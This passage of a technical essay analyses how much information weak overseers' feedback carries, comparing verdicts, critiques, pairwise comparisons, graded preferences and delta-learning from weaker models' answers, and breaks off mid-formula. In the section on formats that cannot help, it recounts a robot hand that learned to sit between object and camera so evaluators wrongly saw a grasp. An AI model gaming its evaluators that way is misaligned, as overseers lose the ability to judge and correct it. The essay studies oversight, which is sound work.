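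AI overseers have thresholds too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's criteria, and the overseers could always see a review that exposed the problem. The study varied how much detail the assistant gave about the checks it had supposedly made. The overseers caught almost every bad recommendation at every level of detail. But one of them rejected 58% of the good recommendations when the assistant described no checks, and 96% when the description was most elaborate. Its accuracy would therefore have dropped from about 70% to about 52%. Someone who saw only the 52% might conclude that the model couldn't recognise a bad recommendation.

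Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight as well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when people make decisions with AI assistance, measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI don't show whether the assistance has shifted their threshold.

### An overseer who accepts everything

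Consider 100 answers, half of them correct. The overseer accepts them all, so the verdicts are 50% accurate and carry no information. The overseer also reports high or low confidence in each acceptance.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct answers | 40 | 10 |
| 50 wrong answers | 20 | 30 |

Confidence is high on 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer accepted with high confidence is correct two times in three, and one accepted with low confidence is correct one time in four. With the binary entropy H(p) from the earlier calculation, the information per answer is

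H(0.6) − ½ H(0.8) − ½ H(0.4) ≈ 0.9710 − 0.3610 − 0.4855 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who accepts only the high-confidence answers will accept 40 of the correct ones and reject 30 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%, even though the overseer has learned nothing new and the reports are the same as before.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an almost exact real case. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single change made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time. They then took the scores from which the model picks its answer and subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. The valid conclusion had the higher difference in 88.7% of valid–invalid pairs, but all the differences were on the YES side of the threshold, which is why the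 model always answered YES.

A single adjustment to the threshold, which the researchers fitted on arguments with other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median score worked about as well and requires no labels, but it assumes that half the conclusions are valid. Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy to 81.9%, mainly by moving the scores back to the threshold.

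A model's stated confidence can also be informative, even without access to its internal scores. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI with any prompt. But when an AI-written message was paired with a human-written one, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the two correctly in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did so in only 20% to 34% of pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance, so they were also informative, but only to someone who knew to reverse them.

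In all these cases the overseer has some sensitivity and a bad threshold. In the classical theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the threshold, so an overseer with d′ = 0 should have uninformative confidence too. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reports an apparent exception. Students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. The analysis covered the last quarter of the test for 33 students who had scored no better than chance on the first three quarters. These students were still at chance overall, but they were right 9 percentage points more often when they had some confidence than when they said they were guessing. Oddly, their confident answers were close to chance and their guesses were below it. With a standard error of 4 points and only 33 students, this is weak evidence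 that confidence can be informative when sensitivity is zero.

### An overseer who sometimes finds a real flaw

Now suppose an overseer finds a real, checkable flaw in 10% of wrong answers, such as a test case on which a program fails. The overseer never reports a false flaw, rejects every answer found to have a real one, and flips a coin on the rest. The verdict is then right for 50% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones (10% from found flaws and 45% from coin flips). On a balanced set, the verdicts are 52.5% accurate, and each carries about 0.0018 bits of information about whether the answer is correct.

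Anyone who knows which rejections rest on a found flaw can ignore the coin flips. A found flaw settles the matter, and the absence of one is slight evidence that the answer is correct. The information per answer is then

H(0.05) − ½ H(0.1) ≈ 0.2864 − 0.2345 ≈ 0.052 bits,

or about 29 times as much. One bit takes at least 550 bare verdicts, but only about 19 answers when the overseer marks the found flaws.

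The advantage of marked flaws over verdicts grows as the overseer gets weaker. If the overseer finds flaws in a small share q of the wrong answers, a verdict carries about 0.18q² bits, while the marked flaws carry about q/2 bits.

| Share of wrong answers with a found flaw | Verdict accuracy | Bits per verdict | Bits per answer with found flaws marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.049 | 0.31 |
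| 10% | 52.5% | 0.0018 | 0.052 |
| 1% | 50.25% | 0.000018 | 0.0050 |

In the binary noisy-label model, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the overseer's edge over chance, because that edge is spread evenly over every verdict. If the overseer's knowledge is concentrated in a few cases, and the overseer can point to them, the number needed grows much more slowly as the edge shrinks. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect critiques to be useful when verdicts are near chance.

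The result depends heavily on the overseer not reporting false flaws. If the overseer reports a nonexistent flaw in 1% of correct answers, the flaw reports carry 0.032 bits instead of 0.052. At 5% they carry 0.0066 bits, and at 10% they carry none, because a reported flaw is then equally common in right and wrong answers. If someone can check the reports by running the failing test case and discard the false ones, the full 0.052 bits are available again.

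One bit of feedback per answer is enough in both examples, provided the overseer knows which answers to reject. The overseer with the bad threshold could reject whenever confidence is low, and the overseer who finds flaws could accept every answer in which they find none, instead of flipping a coin. Those verdicts would be 55% accurate and would carry all 0.052 bits. The binary noisy-label model gives only 0.0072 bits for the same accuracy because it assumes equal error rates on right and wrong answers.

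In practice overseers don't always manage this, and their reasons can help separate good rejections from bad ones. When the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment rejected a bad recommendation, they named the criterion it had broken 98% of the time. When they rejected a good one and the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, about 60% of their reasons were that they couldn't match the evidence to a restaurant. A rejection without a reason doesn't distinguish these cases. Adding the labels eliminated this complaint but not all the mistaken rejections.

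### When no format helps

Suppose that everything the overseer can say, S, is independent of whether the answer is right, Y, so that I(Y; S) = 0. By the data-processing inequality, any verdict, score, critique or explanation derived from S also carries no information about Y, so neither asking for more detail nor choosing a better threshold can help.

Longer feedback can even do harm, because it gives a student more chances to find patterns that aren't there. If 1,000 phrases each appear at random in about half of the critiques, and 100 answers have trusted labels, the phrase that best matches those labels will agree with them about 66% of the time by luck alone, but it will be right only half the time on new answers.

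*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes how this can happen even to careful people. In one experiment, human evaluators watched flat images of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it appeared to be grasping it. The images didn't contain the information needed to tell the difference, so detailed written feedback on each clip would have been no more informative than a binary verdict.

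Villuri and colleagues built a test in which their method should find nothing when the model can't do the task. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was correct. On long paths, the difference between its YES and NO scores ranked a correct position above a wrong one in only 54% of pairs. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did so in 58%. On short paths the figures were 59% and 70%, so the activations contained information about the correct answer that the YES and NO scores only partly reflected. The same comparison on the logic task gave 89% and 96%.

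It is much harder to show that an overseer knows nothing than to show that the overseer knows something, because any successful feedback format proves that S contains some information, while a failed one only rules out that format with that way of reading it.

### Correctness, improvement and wishes

So far Y has meant whether an answer is right. Feedback can also be about which change would improve the answer or what the overseer wants. An overseer whose verdicts on correctness are at chance may still be informative about either.

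An engineer who reviews an estimate of the load on a bridge may notice that it leaves out the wind, so the true load must be higher. The engineer may have no idea whether the omission is large enough to make the estimate unacceptable. A verdict would then be a guess, but feedback to raise the estimate would always be correct.

Directions can carry more information than even perfect verdicts. Suppose the student has to find a number between 1 and 1,024. A perfect verdict on a random guess carries only about 0.011 bits, because it is almost always "wrong". If the student instead guesses the middle of the remaining range, a perfect "higher" or "lower" carries one bit, and ten of them are enough to find the number. A direction that is right only 75% of the time still carries 0.19 bits, about 17 times as much as the perfect verdict. The difference matters most when the student never produces a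 correct answer for verdicts to reinforce.

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is correct is still usually the best available source on what they want. For example, someone who can't check a million lines of code can still state that the program must not delete customer records. Casper and colleagues model feedback as a function of the human, the example and random noise, and treat the human's wishes as the thing to learn. On that view, feedback can contain a great deal of information about the person who gave it even when it contains none about whether the answer is correct.

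However, knowing what people want doesn't solve the problem of checking whether they got it. The people who watched the robot hand wanted it to grasp the object and could have said so clearly, but they couldn't tell which clips showed a grasp. People also disagree about what they want. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects and point out that standard methods treat the disagreement as noise. An overseer's idea of an improvement can also conflict with correctness, for instance if an edit makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

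### Conditions for a richer format to help

A richer format should help near chance if it meets all of the following conditions.

1. The overseer's impressions depend on the thing that training is meant to teach, whether that is correctness, the direction of improvement or the overseer's wishes.
2. The verdict leaves some of this out, even with the best threshold. An experiment that compares critiques with badly thresholded verdicts may mostly be measuring the threshold, which one number could fix. Competent annotators' judgments may leave out very little, as the HelpSteer2-Preference results suggest.
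3. The overseer can express what is missing. Villuri and colleagues' best results came from reading a model's activations, and nobody can do that with a human reviewer.
4. Whoever uses the feedback can interpret it. As *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) notes, making the best use of a signal requires knowing or estimating how common each possible truth is and how the signal depends on it.
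5. The feedback adds something that the student can't easily get from the answer itself.
6. The training method keeps the added information.

A small set of trusted answers can show how to read an overseer's feedback, but it has to resemble the material the overseer will judge. Laubrock trained probes on the internal activations of several open models to separate human from AI writing in newspaper articles, but the probes ranked chat messages the wrong way round. Training one model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts likewise improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chats. Trusted answers are less necessary when feedback points to flaws that can be checked, and some methods instead ask overseers to predict one another's answers.

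Laubrock's results also show why it matters what the student could find without the overseer. Classifiers that only counted words separated human from AI texts at least as well as the probes did. Villuri and colleagues similarly found that, when models wrote their own answers instead of judging given ones, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. In both cases the signal was real, but someone with labelled examples could get it without the model's internal states.

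A fair experiment would collect verdicts and richer feedback from the same overseers on the same answers, choose the best threshold for the verdicts, and give both groups of students the same trusted labels. It would also allot the same amount of overseer time to each kind of feedback, since an overseer who takes ten minutes to write a critique could have given several verdicts in that time.

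## Pairwise comparisons against absolute judgments

Comparing two answers is the most common alternative to judging them one at a time. An overseer who can't tell whether either of two proofs is valid may still notice that one justifies a step the other skips. Researchers have modelled such judgments since the 1920s, and the formula behind most reward models comes from that work.

### Why accuracy depends on the pair

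Thurstone's model, from 1927, gives every item a hidden quality w. A person who compares A with B perceives the difference in quality plus a random error, and picks A if the total is positive. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation s, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (w_A − w_B) / s )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, replaces Φ with the logistic function:

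P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(w_A − w_B) / s ) )

The two curves have nearly the same shape. The reward-model formula given earlier is the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1 and the learned score r in place of w.

Neither model has a fixed accuracy p. Under Bradley–Terry, a quality gap of 0.04 noise units (0.04s) gives an accuracy of 51%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, 1.1 gives 75% and 2.2 gives 90%. An overseer whose average accuracy is near chance can therefore still judge some pairs well. Someone who is right 75% of the time on 4% of the pairs, and guesses on the rest, is right 51% of the time overall. If the trainer knows which pairs make up the 4%, a comparison carries about 0.0075 bits on average instead of 0.00029, or 26 times as much. The trainer can also raise accuracy by choosing pairs that are further apart in quality, which the binary noisy-label model cannot describe.

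Signal detection theory gives a baseline for how much more accurate the same person should be at comparing two answers than at judging one answer right or wrong. Suppose the overseer forms a separate, equally noisy impression of each answer, with sensitivity d′. With the best threshold, a judgment of a single answer is right with probability Φ(d′/2). If one answer is correct and the other wrong, choosing the one that made the better impression is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). An accuracy of 51% on single answers then corresponds to 51.4% on comparisons. This larger margin over chance doubles the information per judgment, but the overseer has to read two answers for each comparison, so comparing yields no more information per answer read.

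Real comparisons can beat this baseline for two reasons. First, they need no threshold, which is why the model that accepted every argument in Villuri and colleagues' test could still usually rank the valid one higher. Second, errors that affect both answers equally cancel. A reviewer who underestimates a question's difficulty will be too harsh on both answers but may still rank them correctly.

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

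Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. They randomly assigned each person either to answer each question with a number or to see the questions in pairs and choose the one with the larger answer. To make the two groups comparable, they converted the numerical answers into orderings by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and they counted a tie as half an error.

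*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, revises the figures for the same seven tasks. The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, repeats the revised figures. The percentages below are the share of answers that were wrong, except for taglines and search results, which have no true answer. For those two tasks, the percentages are how often people disagreed.

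| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, revised | Scoring, revised | Median seconds to compare / score, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31 / 70 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% | 316 / 525 |
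| Quality of a tagline | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Relevance of a search result | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% | 105 / 185 |

City distances are the best evidence in the 2014 table that comparisons can work when absolute judgments fail. Orderings derived from people's mileage estimates were wrong 46% of the time, which is close to chance, while direct comparisons were wrong only 17% of the time. Someone may not know how many miles separate San Francisco from Austin but still know that they are farther apart than Charlotte and Boston. Comparisons helped much less with spelling, where the error rates were 46% and 40%, probably because comparing two paragraphs still requires finding the mistakes in both.

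The revised table reduces the 46% to 20%. If the roughly 50 people in each group contributed eight pairs apiece, the remaining 3-point advantage is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Another result suggests that the original figure was not entirely wrong. Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen people and measured how well the resulting order matched the true one with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For city distances, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores in all versions. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which is hard to reconcile with individuals misordering only 20%, unless a few wild guesses distorted the averages. Until someone reanalyses the raw data, the circle and piano-note tasks are safer evidence, because comparing was better by about 10 points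 in every version.

Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks. In the revised figures, it took 27% to 56% less time for the same questions, though it also produced fewer answers because each comparison used two questions. The 2014 table shows larger savings for two tasks, with 305 seconds for scoring city distances and 144 seconds for comparing paragraphs.

The data-processing inequality would rule out such results if people compared two items by first scoring each one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items this way. Differences in how people use number scales can't explain the gap, since each ordering came from one person's scores.

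### A rule for choosing between them

A comparison can take only two values and a score can take many, so a comparison may carry less information even when it is less noisy. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format can recover the qualities of d items from n judgments. They spread the scores evenly over the items and the comparisons evenly over all pairs. They assumed that every quality lies between −B and B, and that the noise has standard deviation t in a score and s in a comparison. They measured accuracy by the minimax risk, which is the average squared error that the best estimation method can guarantee even for the hardest set of qualities.

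With enough judgments, the risk per item for scores is exactly

d t² / n

and for comparisons under Thurstone's model it lies between

0.0008 κ · d s² / n  and  (5/κ²) · d s² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/s) · (1 − Φ(2B/s)). The factor d/n is the same in both formats, so neither the number of items nor the amount of data affects which one is better. Only the noise levels and the range of qualities matter. Comparing is better if (5/κ²)s² is less than t², and scoring is better if 0.0008κs² is more than t². The practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers, measure the noise, and then choose.

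The bounds are too loose to settle most real cases. Since κ is at most 1/4, comparing is certain to be better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

For items of nearly equal quality, where comparisons are close to chance, a direct calculation gives a much sharper threshold. With Gaussian noise, reporting only which item is better keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the gap that reporting the noisy difference as a number would give. Given enough comparisons, the squared error per item is about (π/4) · d s²/n for large d, so comparing beats scoring when s is less than about 1.13t. If people compared by subtracting two independent scores, s would be √2 t, or about 1.41t, and scoring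 would win. The journal version infers from the seven tasks that s is below 1.41t, but whether it is also below 1.13t will depend on the task.

Learning still requires many comparisons when their accuracy is near chance. The theorem applies only once n exceeds an amount proportional to (s/B)². The edge on a close pair is proportional to the gap divided by s, so this is the same 1/ε² rule.

### People who did both

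Judging distances between cities is very different from judging an AI system's work, and most later studies with human judges measure agreement instead of correctness. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings for each of three genres. Each expert rated the paintings in one genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared 612 pairs on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons still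 produced higher agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions faster and agreed more when making comparisons than when making absolute judgments. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than the standard method, in which an annotator marks every error in one text at a time.

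An older translation study favours ratings over comparisons, but only after data cleaning. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 16 people rated translations on a five-point scale and 14 compared them in pairs. Agreement between people, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was initially 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40). The researchers then adjusted for each person's use of the scale and removed the least consistent raters, which raised agreement on ratings to 0.51. For comparisons, the most effective filter was to drop the translations on which ratings varied most, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports the resulting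 agreement as 0.39. The advantage of ratings therefore comes from the cleaning, which differed between the two formats. Ratings do make it possible to correct for a harsh or generous rater, though, a correction that doesn't apply to comparisons.

The same people can also give opposite answers in the two formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) asked annotators to explain their judgments of model answers. When rating an answer, they mostly described its strengths, but when ranking two, they described the differences. In one case, they rejected a highly rated answer for being "a bit unnatural". Comparisons therefore partly measure something different from ratings, and their greater consistency doesn't show that they are closer to the truth.

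### AI judges

Studies with language models as judges can more easily check answers against a known truth. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell when a response appropriately uses what an assistant knows about its user. Five models judged 403 pairs, each with one appropriate response and one that used too much or too little of that knowledge. They picked the right response in 89.0% of comparisons. When they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the right one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs.

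Comparing's apparent advantage depends on how ties are treated. Ties made up 35.9% of the scored pairs, and the scores put the wrong response ahead in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would make scoring right about 81% of the time, still below the 89% for comparing. But training only on the pairs with different scores would keep almost two-thirds of the data, with labels that were over 98% accurate. A tie also shows that the judge saw no difference worth a point, which a forced choice discards.

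*MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of responses in 47 languages, had models give absolute scores to responses shown either alone or in pairs. Seeing two responses side by side raised the models' accuracy at identifying the better one by up to 18 percentage points. Much of the benefit of comparing may therefore come from seeing a second response rather than from having to choose between the two, and a trainer can get that benefit while still collecting absolute scores.

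In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence for scoring. They took pairs of chatbot responses, recorded which one a model preferred, and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. Averaged over four open models, the rewriting reversed about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the preferences derived from scores. The experiment measures stability rather than accuracy, so a judge who gave every response a 5 would appear perfectly stable.

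A second test by Tripathi and colleagues avoids that problem. They used pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, so a tie was the correct result. When the models scored the responses, 85% to 93% of pairs tied, depending on the model. When they compared the responses, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although they had that option. Their choices leaned towards the responses with the irrelevant features.

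This matters more as an overseer's accuracy approaches chance. Suppose the correct answer is better by 0.04 noise units and an assertive tone adds 0.5 to an answer's perceived quality. Under Bradley–Terry, the overseer is right 63% of the time when the correct answer is the assertive one and 39% of the time when the incorrect answer is. If both cases are equally common, average accuracy is still 51%, as it would be without the bias, but a model trained on the labels would mainly learn tone.

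### Asking how much better

An overseer can also say how much better one response is than the other. If the overseer is guessing on most pairs, these grades could help identify the few it judges well. A trainer could then give pairs with stronger preferences more weight, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. For Llama 2, Meta instead required a larger difference in reward for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The developers had to choose the numbers in both cases.

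Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the data. If Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the difference in reward, their model makes the probability of a grade no higher than k

P(grade ≤ k) = σ( ζ_k − Δ )

where σ is the logistic function, higher grades favour A more strongly, and the thresholds ζ_k mark where one grade gives way to the next. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. With a single threshold at zero, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

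On RewardBench, a Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors, compared with 433 for one trained on plain Bradley–Terry. Its errors, measured as a difference in reward, were 87% smaller on average. This second figure overstates the improvement because the method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards on a smaller scale.

Newer ways of using the grades don't always beat older ones. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three base models on two datasets and two benchmarks. Their main method had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations, a variant of it in one, and an older method in the other four. The grades are clearly worth using, but the choice of formula makes little difference.

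The method also tolerates some kinds of bad grading. Shifting every grade by one level left average accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones did no harm, and the model still learned something when half were random. But on new pairs, the trained model predicted the exact grade only 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, so fine distinctions between grades are hard to learn. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that five levels worked almost as well as knowing the exact probability that people would prefer each answer. But it sampled its grades from a formula instead of asking people, which guaranteed that the grades were informative. None of these experiments involved overseers whose accuracy was near chance, and whose "much better" may be no more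 reliable than their "slightly better".

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison without a grade carries at most one bit, like a verdict. Choosing the best of m answers raises the limit to log₂ m bits, or two bits for four answers. Shah and colleagues cover this case in the 2015 version of their theory and find that it changes only the constants, not the rate at which error falls with more data. They also cite advice from psychology against asking people to compare more than about seven things at once.

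The theory requires a chain of comparisons connecting every item to every other, because without one the items can't be placed on a single scale. Preference data for language models usually lacks such a chain, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that the missing comparisons can matter even with unlimited data. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes better limericks. Two people may agree on every comparison and still want different models, because one cares more about medicine. Their comparison data is identical, so no algorithm that uses only this data can pick the right model for both.

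The more serious omission for oversight is that a comparison can't show whether either answer is any good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) make this point about robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. If two movements are both poor, a person can say only that neither is preferable. They instead ask people to rate one movement at a time, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". With simulated feedback, their method matched or beat methods that learn from comparisons on several walking and running tasks. They also cite an earlier study in which people found ratings less demanding than comparisons, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues' times suggest.

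Zhao and colleagues use pairwise comparisons to order the paintings and fix the scale with a small set of paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. These anchors reduced the average difference between two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale. An overseer of AI systems could similarly anchor comparisons with a few answers of known quality. Without such answers, a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred proof is right or only the better of two wrong ones.

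## Training on the difference between two weak answers

A trainer who knows that one proof is better than another may not need to know whether either is valid. If a bad answer differs from a worse one in a useful way, training can push the student further in that direction, perhaps past both answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this can work even with answers from models weaker than the student.

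They hypothesize that for some natural pairs of answers, preference tuning makes the student's answers better than the chosen answer, even though the chosen answer is no better than what the student already produces. Training the student to imitate the chosen answer in such a pair would not help, or would even do harm.

The formula behind DPO allows for this. Imitation simply raises the probability of the chosen answer. DPO instead minimises

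−log σ( β log[ π(A) / π₀(A) ] − β log[ π(B) / π₀(B) ] )

for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B. Here π is the probability that the student gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant that controls how far the student moves. Only the rise in A's probability relative to B's matters. Nothing in the formula stops the student once its own answers are as good as A.

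### Counting headings

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
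| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The student trained to prefer three headings to two never saw an answer with more than three, yet it learned to turn almost every word into a heading. The last two rows show that this effect comes from the order of the pair rather than from preference tuning alone.

The experiment also illustrates a danger, because it defined more headings as better, while a person who prefers three headings to two doesn't want 81. A program counted the headings, so every pair was ranked correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn from weak answers, but it didn't test learning from weak judgments.

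### From 57.2 to 63.4

The main experiment replaced an expensive part of Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. In the original recipe, strong models, some with around 70 billion parameters, write the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had one small model write all the chosen answers and an even smaller one from the same family write all the rejected ones. This produced about 265,000 pairs, none of them scored by a judge.

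| Preference data | Average score of chosen model | Average score of rejected model | Average score of 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | much stronger models | mixed | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. "Weak" is not quite accurate for the best pair, since the 3B model's average was slightly above the student's. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the 3B model scored 63.1% and the student 31.2%, so the student's rise to 42.6% may just be catching up to a stronger model. The 1.5B and 0.5B models provide clearer evidence, because both scored below the student on grade-school mathematics (66.2% and 39.2%), and training on their answers still raised the student's score from 76.0%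 to 79.8%.

In a pilot experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it was trained to imitate the chosen answers in a dataset of answer pairs written by weaker models, but rose to 64.5 with preference tuning on the same pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a similar contrast in a full training pipeline. Imitation lowered a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas preference tuning raised it to 72.9. Here, though, the chosen answers came from a much stronger model, which averaged 83.2.

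Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Training an 8B student to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's helped about as much as training it to prefer the far stronger DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones. They also had a single model write all the solutions and paired them by whether the final answer was right. The student improved from about 71.1% to at least 71.9% even when it was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But wrong answers presumably come with worse reasoning on average, so part of the gain may be a general effect of preference tuning on this student. By contrast, reversing the pairs hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

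### Pairs that hurt

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Student models generally improved more when the chosen and rejected answers were further apart in quality, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Larger gaps brought no further gain.

Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from either the 32B or the 14B. Training lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones, which DPO permits as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls more. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

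*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another failure with two search agents from the ZeroSearch family, which learn to search using a simulated search engine. Training a stronger student to prefer the 7B agent's work to the 3B agent's lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on questions that require several searches. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two agents differed in more than skill because they had adapted to simulations of different difficulty.

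The student's architecture can matter too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. Training on the Olmo 3 pairs initially made the model less accurate. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks, training improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

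### Two misleading teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each question is a list x of d independent Gaussian random numbers, and the right answer is yes if the weighted sum ⟨θ*, x⟩ is positive and no otherwise. The student and two teachers answer in the same way, each with its own weights. A model's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true weights θ*:

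accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

Suppose one teacher has a cosine of 0.05 and the other −0.05. They are right 51.6% and 48.4% of the time, so a student that is right 80% of the time would do badly to imitate either. Preference tuning raises the probability of the first teacher's answer and lowers that of the second's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. The average update is proportional to

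θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the chosen and rejected teachers, scaled to length 1. The component of this difference along θ* is α_c − α_r, here 0.1. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are.

If the teachers' errors are independent, they disagree on half the questions, and the chosen answer is right in about 53% of those disagreements. More generally, if their accuracies are p_c and p_r and they disagree on a share D of questions, the chosen answer is right in a share

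1/2 + (p_c − p_r) / (2D)

of the disagreements. Mistakes that both teachers make drop out. If these two disagreed on only 10% of questions, the chosen answer would be right in 66% of the disagreements.

If the two teachers' errors are independent, pairing their answers adds no information beyond the separate answers. A teacher who is right 48.4% of the time is as informative as one who is right 51.6% of the time, if the trainer knows to reverse the answers. The proof therefore still follows the arithmetic of the binary noisy-label model, and shows how to use a misleading teacher when the trainer already knows which teacher is worse.

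The theorem also requires that

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨s, v⟩ > 0

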